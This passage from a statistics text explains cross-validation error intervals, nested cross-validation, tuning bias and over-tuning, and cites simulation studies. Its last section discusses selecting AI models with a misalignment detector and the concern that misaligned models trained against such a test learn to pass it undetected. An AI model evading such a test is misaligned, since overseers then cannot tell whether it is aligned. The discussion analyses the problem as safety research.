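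The AUC is an exception even for well-behaved learners. It compares pairs of one positive and one negative case, and ordinary k-fold uses only the pairs within the same fold. With ten folds, that is a tenth of all pairs, and which tenth depends on the random partition. In the simulations of O'Connell and Speiser, five-fold had a lower variance than ten-fold for the AUC at every sample size. An analyst with enough computing time can avoid this noise by dividing the positive and negative cases into folds separately and holding out every combination of one positive and one negative fold. With five folds of each, this takes 25 trainings.

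## Simulations: do the reported confidence intervals hold?

The theorems on confidence intervals mostly cover large samples or stable learners, and an analyst with 900 X-rays can't tell whether they apply. Simulations can test particular cases, because the researcher chooses the distribution and can draw as many new examples as needed to measure the true error. Each repetition draws a new dataset, computes an interval and checks whether it contains the true error. The interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it does. A 90% interval should miss the true error in 10% of repetitions, and 1,000 repetitions measure that rate with a standard deviation of just under one percentage point.

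We can measure a confidence interval's coverage only after choosing which error it should contain, because the same interval can have different coverage for the model error, the pipeline error and the average error of the trained models.

### False positives when comparing two algorithms

An early simulation study, Thomas Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), examined significance tests rather than confidence intervals. It simulated pairs of equally good algorithms and counted how often common tests for a difference in pipeline error wrongly declared one better. At the usual significance level, this should happen 5% of the time.

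In one popular test, researchers trained both algorithms on many random splits and applied a t-test to the differences between their scores, as if the splits were independent. Dietterich found that this test gave far too many false positives, and that a t-test on the ten differences from ten-fold cross-validation gave somewhat too many. If the differences are normally distributed and correlated as Nadeau and Bengio assume in their corrected variance, the calculated false-positive rate is about 15% for ten random 90/10 splits and 57% for a hundred.

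Dietterich proposed the 5×2 test as a replacement:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on the first half, test them on the second, and record the difference between their error rates, $d_{1,1}$.
3. Swap the halves and record $d_{1,2}$.
4. Repeat with four more random divisions, which gives ten differences in all.
5. Compute

$$t = \frac{d_{1,1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{5}(d_{r,1}-d_{r,2})^2}}$$

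and compare it with a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The two training sets in a division have no examples in common, which removes one source of correlation. Suppose the hospital's five pairs of differences are (3.0, 1.0), (2.5, 0.5), (1.0, 3.0), (2.0, 1.0) and (3.5, 0.5) percentage points. The squared gaps within pairs add up to 22, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2.2} = 1.48$ and $t$ is $3.0/1.48 = 2.02$. The threshold at the 5% level is 2.57, so the difference is not significant, even though the same algorithm did better all ten times.

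The test is cautious partly because its numerator uses only one of the ten differences. It also compares the algorithms at half the training size, 450 images instead of 900, and the algorithm that does better with 450 may not do better with 900.

### A 90% interval that misses 31% of the time

The simplest confidence interval for a single algorithm's error is computed as if the $n$ held-out losses were independent. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and for 90% coverage the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the cross-validation average. Bates and colleagues call this the naive interval. They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label. The learner was sparse logistic regression, which sets most coefficients to zero. The best possible classifier would have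 been wrong 20% of the time.

The intervals missed the model error, which was their target, 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Correlations between held-out losses explain nearly all of this shortfall. The naive formula gave a variance 2.65 times too small, so intervals meant to extend 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate extended only about 1.01. An unbiased, normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.01 standard errors from its target 31% of the time.

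### The Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani interval

Bates and colleagues set the width of the confidence interval by estimating how far the cross-validation estimate typically is from the model error. They can't observe this distance directly, so they imitate the comparison by setting aside one fold, cross-validating on the rest and comparing the result with the loss on the fold set aside.

Let $h$ be a model trained on everything except the outer fold, $\widehat{R}_{\text{in}}$ the cross-validation average from the same training data, and $E_{\text{out}}$ the mean loss of $h$ on the outer fold. Then

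$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R}_{\text{in}} - R(h))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R}_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}})^2\big]}_{a} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(E_{\text{out}} - R(h))^2\big]}_{b}.$$

The left side is the wanted mean squared error. Term $a$ is larger because $E_{\text{out}}$ comes from a finite number of examples, and subtracting $b$ removes that extra noise. The formula has no cross-term because, once the training data are given, $E_{\text{out}}$ has mean $R(h)$ and its noise is unrelated to $\widehat{R}_{\text{in}}$. Both terms on the right can be estimated:

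1. Divide the data into $k$ folds and set one aside.
2. Run cross-validation on the other $k-1$ folds, which gives $\widehat{R}_{\text{in}}$.
3. Train one model on all $k-1$ folds and test it on the fold set aside, which gives $E_{\text{out}}$.
4. Record $(\widehat{R}_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}})^2$ as an estimate of $a$, and the variance of the losses in the outer fold divided by their number as an estimate of $b$.
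5. Repeat for every fold and for many random partitions, then subtract the average $b$ from the average $a$.
6. Multiply by $(k-1)/k$, because the full dataset is larger than the ones used here, and take the square root.

Suppose the hospital uses ten folds and finds an average $a$ of 14.0 squared percentage points and an average $b$ of 11.7. The difference is 2.3, which gives a standard error of 1.44 percentage points after step 6, compared with 1.08 from the naive formula. The result is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, so a few partitions aren't enough, and Bates and colleagues used 200. They also keep the standard error between the naive value and $\sqrt{k}$ times that value, since estimates outside this range are implausible.

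The interval's centre needs a correction too. The inner models train on only $k-2$ folds, so their average loss, $\widehat{R}_{\text{nested}}$, is usually too high. Ordinary cross-validation trains on $k-1$ folds, and the difference between the two averages shows how much one more fold helps. If the error falls with training size like a constant plus a multiple of $1/m$, the bias to subtract is

$$\left(1 + \frac{k-2}{k}\right)\big(\widehat{R}_{\text{nested}} - \widehat{R}\big).$$

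The 1 accounts for the step from training on $k-2$ folds to training on $k-1$, and the fraction accounts for the step to the full dataset. The correction can work even for a learning curve of a different shape. On the curve used earlier, $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{m}$, with ten folds and 900 images, the expected average is 12.45% when training on eight folds and 12.03% when training on nine. The corrected value is 11.69%, and the true expected error of the final model is 11.67%.

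Bates and colleagues chose the model error as the interval's target because the decomposition into $a$ and $b$ works for it, and they knew of no similar estimate for the pipeline error. The same paper's independence theorem for least squares still allows a valid interval for the model error, but it means that in linear regression this interval has to be wider than one for the pipeline error.

### Coverage and cost

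The table shows how often the confidence intervals miss the model error, which should be 10% of the time. The second row is close to the opening example but uses a transformation designed to improve intervals for error rates. For the crime data, Bates and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 or 100 communities from a real dataset of 1,994 and used the rest to measure the true error.

| Setting | Naive interval misses | Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani interval misses | Relative width |
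|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 observations, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 observations, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 200 observations, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso, 50 observations, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso, 100 observations, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates, 50 communities | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
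| Crime rates, 100 communities | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |

The wider interval was better in every row, though it still missed too often in three of the four smallest samples. Miss rates for the pipeline error were within four percentage points of those in the table, except for the lasso with 50 observations, where both intervals' rates were six points lower. The naive interval works better when observations greatly outnumber features. For least squares with 20 features, its coverage was poor up to about 400 observations.

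Simple hold-out intervals were also unreliable in the smallest samples. With 50 communities, a test set of ten and a final model refitted on all 50, the interval failed to contain the model error 34% of the time.

The method requires many trainings. Each partition into $k$ folds takes $k(k+1)/2$, because a model trained without folds 3 and 7, for example, can be used both when fold 3 is the outer fold and when fold 7 is. That is 55 trainings for ten folds and 11,000 for 200 such partitions, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. Logistic regression on a small dataset still finishes in seconds, but if a network takes an hour to train once, all 11,000 trainings would take about 15 months on one machine.

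Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, avoid the retraining for a limited class of models. In ridge regression and spline smoothing, the predictions on the training data are a fixed matrix $H$ times the labels. The held-out errors for any group of examples $I$ then follow from the fit on all the data:

$$y_I - \hat{y}_I^{\,(-I)} = (\mathbf{1} - H_{II})^{-1}(y_I - \hat{y}_I).$$

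Here $\hat{y}_I^{\,(-I)}$ are the predictions of a model trained without the group, $H_{II}$ is the part of $H$ for the group, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. For a single example with a residual of 3 and a diagonal entry of 0.25, the held-out error is $3/0.75 = 4$. Applying the formula to every fold and every pair of folds gives the exact interval from one fit.

The matrix algebra also takes computation, so the method saves the most when there are many folds. Cao and Stringer give a formula for the number of folds at which the method and retraining take equal computation. With 900 observations and 20 features, that number is between 18 and 20, so retraining still takes less computation for the usual five or ten folds. The method also requires squared loss and a fixed penalty matrix, which excludes neural networks and the lasso.

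### Thirteen methods on nineteen data sources

Bates and colleagues tested their interval mainly on linear models. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, ran a much broader comparison of 13 methods without proposing one of their own. They measured how often each method's intervals contained the model error and the pipeline error. If a theorem had been proved about a method's own target, they also measured how often the intervals contained that target. All intervals were meant to have 95% coverage.

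Most settings had 500 repetitions, with datasets of 100 to 10,000 observations and another 100,000 observations to measure the true errors. Few real tables are large enough for this. One of the 19 data sources was a table of 11 million simulated particle collisions. For seven others, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on real tables and used it to generate millions of similar rows. Three more used correlations estimated from medical data, and the other eight came from existing simulators.

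The first round used linear and logistic regression, ridge-penalized versions of both, decision trees and random forests. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues dropped interval methods whose average coverage was more than ten percentage points too low or whose intervals were more than about twice the ideal width. The most successful interval methods went on to a second round with boosted trees and a small neural network, both tuned in every run, and a tuned lasso on data with up to 6,400 features.

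The 5×2 procedure, which other researchers had adapted to give an interval for a single model, did poorly. For random forests, its coverage was about 90% on small datasets and dropped sharply on larger ones. The interval narrows as the dataset grows, but its centre still estimates the error of a forest trained on half the data.

The interval that Bayle and colleagues proposed in 2020 had a milder form of the same problem. Its formula is almost identical to the naive one, and it is meant to cover the average error of the trained models. Coverage of that average stayed stable as the datasets grew, while coverage of the model error and pipeline error fell for learners that kept improving with more data. The intervals were generally good, though somewhat too narrow, except for decision trees, where they failed. Coverage for trees got worse with more folds and was lowest for leave-one-out.

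Three methods came out best. One was the Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani interval, and the other two were Nadeau and Bengio's corrected variance for random splits and their conservative estimator, which compares results from separate halves of the data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend these settings:

| Observations | Method | Trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani, five folds, at least 25 partitions | 375 |
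| Up to 100 | Conservative estimator, 25 pairs of halves, at least 10 splits of each | 510 |
| More than 100 | Corrected variance, at least 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 |
| More than 100 | Conservative estimator, 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits of each | 105 |

On larger datasets, the conservative estimator had slightly better coverage than the corrected variance, but its intervals were somewhat wider. The corrected variance is the more practical choice for the hospital because it requires less computation. If the hospital's 25 scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the 95% interval extends 2.6 points on each side of the average.

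Each method's intervals covered the model error and the pipeline error at similar rates. The two errors are different quantities, but in these settings the differences between fitted models were usually small compared with the width of the intervals. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues warn that the gap can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests when there are many features.

The main ranking leaves out three regression datasets on which every method performed very poorly under squared error. These datasets had extreme outliers, heavy-tailed outcomes or strongly correlated features, and a few very large losses can dominate both the average and its estimated variance. Coverage improved considerably with a loss that limits the influence of extreme values. For data like these, changing the loss may help more than looking for a better interval.

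### Comparing two nearly identical fits

People often use cross-validation to choose between two settings of the same algorithm. The lasso comparison by Bayle and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that intervals for the difference in error can be badly wrong even when each model's own interval works well. This can happen even though the difference seems easier to estimate than either error, since both models face the same test examples. The target is again the average error of the trained models, or the difference between two such averages.

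Their proof starts with soft-thresholding, a close relative of the lasso. This method fits a linear regression by least squares, then moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/m$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $m$ the training size. Coefficients that would cross zero become zero. They compare a penalty of $\lambda$ with one of $\lambda + 1$.

If a feature matters, its coefficient is far from zero and the two fits differ by exactly $1/m$. If it doesn't matter, its least-squares estimate is close to zero and may fall below the threshold, in which case both fits set the coefficient to zero and the difference disappears. Replacing a single training example can move the estimate across the threshold and make the difference appear or disappear.

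A rough calculation shows why more data don't help. An irrelevant feature's estimate varies by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and replacing one example moves it by about $1/m$, so it crosses the threshold with a probability of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. A crossing changes the difference between the fits by about $1/m$. The mean squared change is therefore about $1/m^2 \times 1/\sqrt{m}$. The difference in loss has a variance of only about $1/m^2$ from one test example to the next. The central limit theorem requires the ratio

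$$\frac{m \times \text{mean squared change}}{\text{variance of the loss difference}}$$

to go to zero, but here it grows like $\sqrt{m}$. Bayle and colleagues prove that it grows at least this fast, for both soft-thresholding and the lasso, if at least one true coefficient is zero. For one fit assessed alone, the loss varies by a constant amount between test examples and the ratio does go to zero.

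The simulations used ten features, six of them irrelevant, and ten-fold cross-validation on 100 to 100,000 observations. The intervals for a single lasso fit had accurate coverage, but those for the difference between two fits contained the true difference far too rarely. The errors in the estimated difference still looked normally distributed, but the usual formula underestimated their variance, and larger samples did not fix this. The same happened when an inner cross-validation chose the lasso penalty in each fold.

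In the simulations, close comparisons were stable for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, and for soft-thresholding when all ten features mattered. However, analysts rarely know whether some feature is irrelevant, and people usually choose the lasso because they expect many features to be irrelevant.

If each model's own interval is valid, the analyst can build a safe but wide interval for the difference in error. She computes a 97.5% interval for each model, $[L_1, U_1]$ and $[L_2, U_2]$, and reports $[L_1 - U_2,\; U_1 - L_2]$, which covers the difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. Suppose the hospital's two classifiers have error rates of 12% and 13% on the 900 images, and exactly one of them is wrong on 3% of the images. With the simple formula for independent losses, the safe interval extends 4.9 points on each side of the difference,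 while the usual paired interval extends 1.1, so the safe interval would almost never detect a difference between two similar models.

### Small models and tabular data

Nearly all these results come from regressions, trees and small networks trained on tabular data. The benchmark's neural network was trained only on datasets of 5,000 observations, and none of the studies trained a large image classifier. Computing time is one obstacle, since measuring the coverage of the corrected variance with 500 repetitions takes 12,500 trainings for a single architecture and sample size, or more than 16 months at one hour each. The measurement also requires hundreds of separate datasets from the same population, which a hospital with 900 labelled X-rays doesn't have.

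In the simulations, all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If a study includes several X-rays of one patient, or if a new scanner is used after the study, an interval could miss the true value more often than in any of the tables above.

We can also learn little from the simulations about how much uncertainty comes from seeds and tuning. The benchmark included learners with internal randomness, such as random forests, so its coverage figures include the effect of that randomness. But none of the 13 methods estimates this effect separately, and even the best ones tended to do worse for the tuned learners, whose results were more random. The Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani interval did notably worse for the neural network, where the researchers could use only three partitions. Nearly all its standard errors there came from the limits on plausible values rather than from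 the estimated terms $a$ and $b$.

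## Experiments on tuning and on choosing the best model

The setting with the best held-out score in a tuning search probably got that score partly by luck, so it will usually do worse on new data. The size of the drop depends on how much the candidates' true performance differs and how noisy their scores are.

### The winner's score

Suppose the hospital trains ten models that differ only in their seeds. Their true accuracies (the proportions of X-rays they classify correctly) have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The hospital scores each model on a separate set of about 1,000 new images, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1^2} = 1.02$ points. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model's score will be, on average, about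 1.6 points above the mean.

Very little of this lead is real. With $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ for the spread of the true accuracies and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ for the noise,

$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \times \text{lead in the scores},$$

which is $0.038 \times 1.57 = 0.06$ points here. If the hospital uses the winner's own score to predict its accuracy, the prediction will typically be off by 1.6 points. The average over all ten models will typically be off by only 0.4.

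Training more models increases the winner's apparent lead much more than its real lead. With 100 seeds, the winner would appear 2.6 points better than average but would actually be 0.1 points better. More of the lead is real when the candidates' true performance differs more. The table shows this for ten models, with the noise held at 1 point.

| Spread of true accuracies | Winner's lead in the scores | Winner's true lead |
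|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1.6 points | 0.06 points |
| 1 point | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 points | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |

In the bottom row, the winner's score overestimates its true performance by only 0.7 points, while the average over all models underestimates it by 2.8 points. A search over learning rates may give results more like these, because a badly chosen learning rate can ruin a model.

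If the hospital scores all ten models on the same 1,000 images, an easy set raises every score together. This shared noise doesn't change which model scores best or by how much, but averaging over the ten models doesn't remove it.

### Nested cross-validation as an algorithm

Nested cross-validation tests the winner on data that the search never used. It needs $K$ outer folds, $L$ inner folds and a list of $C$ candidate settings:

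1. Divide the data into $K$ outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the rest into $L$ inner folds. Run ordinary cross-validation on them for every candidate.
3. Pick the candidate with the best inner average and train it on everything outside the outer fold.
4. Score this model once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the $K$ outer scores.

The inner searches take $K \times L \times C$ fits, as *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes, and step 3 adds another $K$. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 candidates, the hospital needs 1,255 fits. (The Bates-Hastie-Tibshirani interval, which its authors also call nested cross-validation, involves no tuning.)

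The inner scores of the winners are still too good, but the hospital uses them only to choose. The outer average has no such bias, because tuning happens inside each run. If the search picks a poor setting that scored well by chance, the outer score will be worse. Eve and colleagues regard this loss as part of the procedure's performance rather than a bias to remove.

The search may pick different hyperparameters in each outer fold. It might pick a learning rate of 0.001 in three folds and 0.01 in the other two, so the outer average estimates the error of the whole pipeline rather than the error of either setting. The pipeline here consists of trying 50 settings with five-fold cross-validation and training a model with the best one.

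To get a model to deploy, the hospital should repeat the search on all 900 images, then train a model with the winning setting on all of them. This takes another 251 fits. A 2003 review of gene-expression studies, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, gives the same advice for cross-validation in general. If the hospital deployed the best of the five outer models and quoted its outer score, that score would again be too good.

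Every choice that depends on scores has to be made inside the loop. If the hospital runs nested cross-validation separately for ten methods and reports the lowest of the ten averages, that average will tend to underestimate the chosen method's error. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) avoids this by using five inner folds to choose among whole pipelines and five outer folds only to score the chosen one. The choice of when to stop training also belongs inside the loop. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) had only 364 samples for a neural network with about 50,000 parameters. The researchers set aside a fifth of each outer training set to choose the stopping point, and used each outer fold once.

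Nested cross-validation corrects only for model selection. As *Model validation in machine learning* points out, it can't correct for unrepresentative patients, wrong labels or an outer split that puts related cases in both the training and test sets.

### Tuning on data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on artificial datasets. Each dataset imitated a small gene-expression study, with 40 patients in two groups of 20 and 6,000 features per patient. Both groups came from the same distribution, so every classifier had a true error of 50%, the same as guessing.

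Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 such datasets and tuned two kinds of classifier. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls the two groups' average profiles towards the overall average, then assigns each patient to the group with the nearer profile. They chose the amount of shrinkage by ten-fold cross-validation. The second, a support vector machine (SVM), separates the groups by the widest possible margin. They chose two of its settings by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new cases.

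| | Shrunken centroids | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-validation error of the best setting | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Mean true error | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Datasets where the best setting's estimate was below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Datasets where it was more than 20 points too low | 22.2% | 25.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 38% for the SVM instead of 22.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the last row.) A researcher with one such dataset would have had about a one-in-five chance of reporting an error below 30% for a classifier that had learned nothing.

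Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple case. If $K$ settings are equally good, the estimates are independent, and each is as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest estimate is below the true error with probability $1 - (1/2)^K$. For ten settings this is 99.9%. In practice, similar settings get similar scores, so a grid of 100 settings behaves like a smaller number of independent ones.

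Nested cross-validation no longer underestimated the error. With an outer leave-one-out loop, its estimates for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, while the true error was 50%. In another simulation, where ten of the 6,000 features differed between the groups, the nested estimate for the SVM was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

Varma and Simon attribute these small overestimates to training on 39 patients instead of 40. The smaller training set can't explain the 54.2%, because on data with no signal the true error is 50% at any training size. A more likely cause is that removing one patient from a balanced sample leaves 19 in that patient's group and 20 in the other. This biases the classifier toward the other group, much as happens when leave-one-out is used with a majority vote.

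### Searching too hard

The selected model's score can overestimate its performance on new data even when the search has picked the best setting. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that searching for too long can also make the chosen model worse.

Cawley and Talbot used kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. In a flexible version, each feature has its own scale for measuring similarity, and all these scales must be tuned. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. On average, this error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then slowly rose as the search fitted the settings to random variation in the sample.

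They then compared the flexible version with a simpler one, which has a single scale for all features, on 13 standard datasets. The simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never be worse. The flexible version had the better leave-one-out score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but on test data it was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on seven. On the heart-disease data, tuning 14 hyperparameters instead of two improved the leave-one-out score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

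Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score used for tuning should above all have low variance. A constant bias does no harm because it leaves the ranking of the settings unchanged, but noise can give a bad setting the best score.

Cawley and Talbot also measured how much the reported error changes if the analyst tunes once on all the data and then cross-validates the winning settings, instead of tuning afresh in each of ten folds. They used the simpler version, which has two hyperparameters. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The median difference was 0.2 points, but the difference was 0.5 points on the thyroid data and 1.2 on the breast-cancer data. Three competing classifiers differed by only 0.2 points on the breast-cancer data when tuned properly, so tuning once could easily change which one seemed best.

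These biases are much smaller than the 12 points in Varma and Simon's simulation. The training sets here were larger, with 140 to 1,300 examples and at most 60 features, and they contained real signal.

Another common shortcut was to tune on the first five of the 100 training sets supplied with each dataset, then use the median settings for all 100. For kernel ridge regression, this lowered the reported error on the heart-disease data by 1.0 points. Part of the reason could be that some test examples had already helped choose the settings, but the bias persisted on artificial data where no example appeared twice. The median of five noisy choices is usually better than a single choice, so the shortcut tests a better-tuned pipeline than an analyst with one training set could run. It also helped the methods with the noisiest tuning most, so it is unreliable even for ranking methods.

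### How many folds the search needs

The inner loop accounts for nearly all the computation in nested cross-validation, so the number of folds it needs matters. Wainer and Cawley (2017) compared tuning methods on 112 two-class datasets in *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters*. They divided each dataset into halves, tuned an SVM on one half by trying 110 combinations of its two settings, trained it on the same half and measured its error on the other. Then they swapped the halves and did the same again. The table compares some of the methods with five-fold cross-validation.

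| Tuning method | Change in test error (points) | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 hold-out | +0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2-fold | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | −0.31 | 0.54 |
| 10-fold | −0.20 | 2.39 |
| 20 bootstrap samples | −0.18 | 4.43 |

When they repeated five-fold cross-validation with a different random partition, the mean error changed by 0.31 points, so they ignored differences up to that size. By this standard, ten folds were no better than two. They recommend two folds for datasets with at least 1,000 examples and three for smaller ones. Using three inner folds instead of five would reduce the hospital's nested procedure from 1,255 fits to 755.

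Two-fold cross-validation works for tuning because tuning only requires ranking the settings. It overstates the error of every setting, but often by similar amounts. The experiment covered SVMs with few hyperparameters and didn't include text data or very large datasets, so the findings may not apply to neural networks with many hyperparameters.

### The case against nesting when choosing a method

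Wainer and Cawley later argued, in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018), that nesting is often unnecessary when the aim is to choose a method rather than report its error. They compared nested cross-validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses a single loop to tune each method and then picks the method with the best tuned score. The flat scores are too optimistic, but if they are so by about the same amount for every method, the right method will still have the best score.

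They tested this with 12 classification methods on 115 datasets. Six times per dataset, they ran flat and nested cross-validation on a random half of the data, trained the method that each procedure picked on that half, and measured its accuracy on the other half. The two procedures picked the same method 62% of the time, compared with 8% for a random pick. Among the three best methods (random forests, SVMs and boosted trees), the picks matched 71% of the time.

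When the two procedures chose different methods, those methods usually had similar accuracies. Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy with the typical gap between a nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half of the data, and found that the difference was on average 0.4 points smaller. Always using random forests reduced accuracy by noticeably more, so it was worthwhile to compare methods, though not to nest the comparison.

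But the bias is not always equal. The 12 methods had at most three hyperparameters each. In the 2010 experiment, flat cross-validation would usually have picked the more flexible version, with a separate scale for each feature, which was often worse. Even among the 12 methods, boosted trees ranked first by flat scores but third by nested scores, while random forests moved from third to first. Boosted trees had one more hyperparameter than either of their two closest rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that this helped the flat score of boosted trees.

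They therefore limit their advice to practitioners who want a good method for one problem, and exclude scientists who want to show that one method beats another. The hospital could use a flat search to choose between two simple classifiers, but it would still need nested cross-validation or new test data to tell doctors what error to expect.

### Over-tuning in recent benchmarks

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search passes over a better setting that it had already found. During a search, the current leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Over-tuning occurs when the final leader has a higher true error than an earlier leader. With $R_{\text{first}}$ and $R_{\text{final}}$ for the true errors of the first and final leaders, and $R_{\text{best}}$ for the lowest true error among all leaders, the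 relative measure is

$$\frac{R_{\text{final}} - R_{\text{best}}}{R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{best}}}.$$

Suppose successive leaders have true errors of 15%, 12% and 13%. The search gained 3 points and then lost 1, so relative over-tuning is one third. If the final leader's true error were 16% instead, relative over-tuning would be 4/3, and the hospital would have done better to keep the first setting it tried.

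Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies. They left out the 38.5% of searches that barely improved on the first setting, because the ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no over-tuning, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the first one. One study had almost no over-tuning, while two had some in more than half of their searches.

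They examined 14,400 of these searches in more detail, each of which tried 500 random combinations of settings on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of over-tuning by 38% compared with a single hold-out, and using 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced them by 47%. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, as for a penalised linear model. This may be why more folds helped here but made little difference for SVMs with two settings.

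In the same analysis, the fitted statistical model estimates that with 500 examples and a single hold-out, the winner's accuracy score is higher than its true accuracy by about 3 points for the linear model and 5 points for CatBoost. Repeated five-fold cross-validation reduces the gap for CatBoost to a little over 2 points.

A search can choose a better model even when its validation score is more misleading. Most searches test every setting on the same split. In 2024, Nagler and co-authors proposed reshuffling the data to give each setting a new split, and found that this often leads to better models, especially with a single hold-out. Schneider and colleagues confirmed the benefit for hold-out searches that maximise the AUC. Reshuffling reduced the odds of over-tuning by 23% and brought the chosen setting 0.6 AUC points closer to the best one tried, but it also made the chosen setting's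 validation score 5.5 points more optimistic.

The likely reason is that, on a fixed split, chance affects the scores of similar settings in the same way. If the validation images happen to favour strong regularisation, all the strongly regularised settings score well, and the search picks one of them. With a new split for each setting, chance no longer raises the scores of a whole group together. But each setting is then scored on its own draw of easy or hard images, so the highest score is more likely to come from an easy draw. Over all the methods and metrics in the data, reshuffling slightly increased over-tuning, so the gain seems to be limited mainly to searches with noisy scores.

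Large benchmarks now use nested designs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tabular datasets. It tried a default and 200 random hyperparameter settings for most models, scoring each setting by eight-fold inner cross-validation. Small datasets had 30 outer splits, so one model on one small dataset required $30 \times 8 \times 201 = 48{,}240$ trainings. The study trained about 25 million models in total.

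For most models, Erickson and colleagues got the best performance by combining the predictions of several tuned settings in a weighted average instead of using only the setting with the best score. This is plausible if the top few scores differ mainly by noise, since the top-scoring setting may then be no better than the others, and averaging several good models often improves predictions.

Some checks for selection bias are too weak to detect it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal representations to predict whether its answers are correct. For one language model, nested cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.905 and ordinary cross-validation gave 0.910. The paper concludes from this that tuning had not inflated the results. But the ordinary run used one fixed setting, so the comparison left out the step that causes most of the bias, which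 is reporting the best score from a search.

### Selecting models with a safety test

A developer can also train several models and keep one that passes a test. MacDermott's 2025 post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies this idea to AI systems that may be misaligned, that is, pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random idea from the list is aligned 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

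Out of 1,000 trained models, 100 are aligned and 90 of these pass, while 90 of the 900 misaligned models also pass. Half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer trains models with new ideas until one passes, which takes 5.6 models on average, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, while the average over all trained models would suggest 10%. Selection helps more here than with ten seeds of one network, where it gained almost nothing because the models were nearly equal, since these models differ greatly and the test detects most of the difference.

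The result depends heavily on the two starting figures. MacDermott considers a case where only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Additional tests can help if their errors are independent. In the original example, a model that passes two independent tests of the same quality has a 90% chance of being aligned, but the chance stays close to 50% if both tests miss the same misaligned models.

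The calculation also assumes that the test plays no part in training. Suppose instead that the developer penalises failure during training, and that every misaligned model that fails the test can learn to pass it through a small change. MacDermott expects, without proof, that training would then mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, so a model that passes would again have about a 10% chance of being aligned.

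Real searches fall in between, because developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a strict division between training signals and tests. Ordinary training objectives already include many signals that correlate with alignment, and the reply argues that some signals are more useful for training and others for testing.

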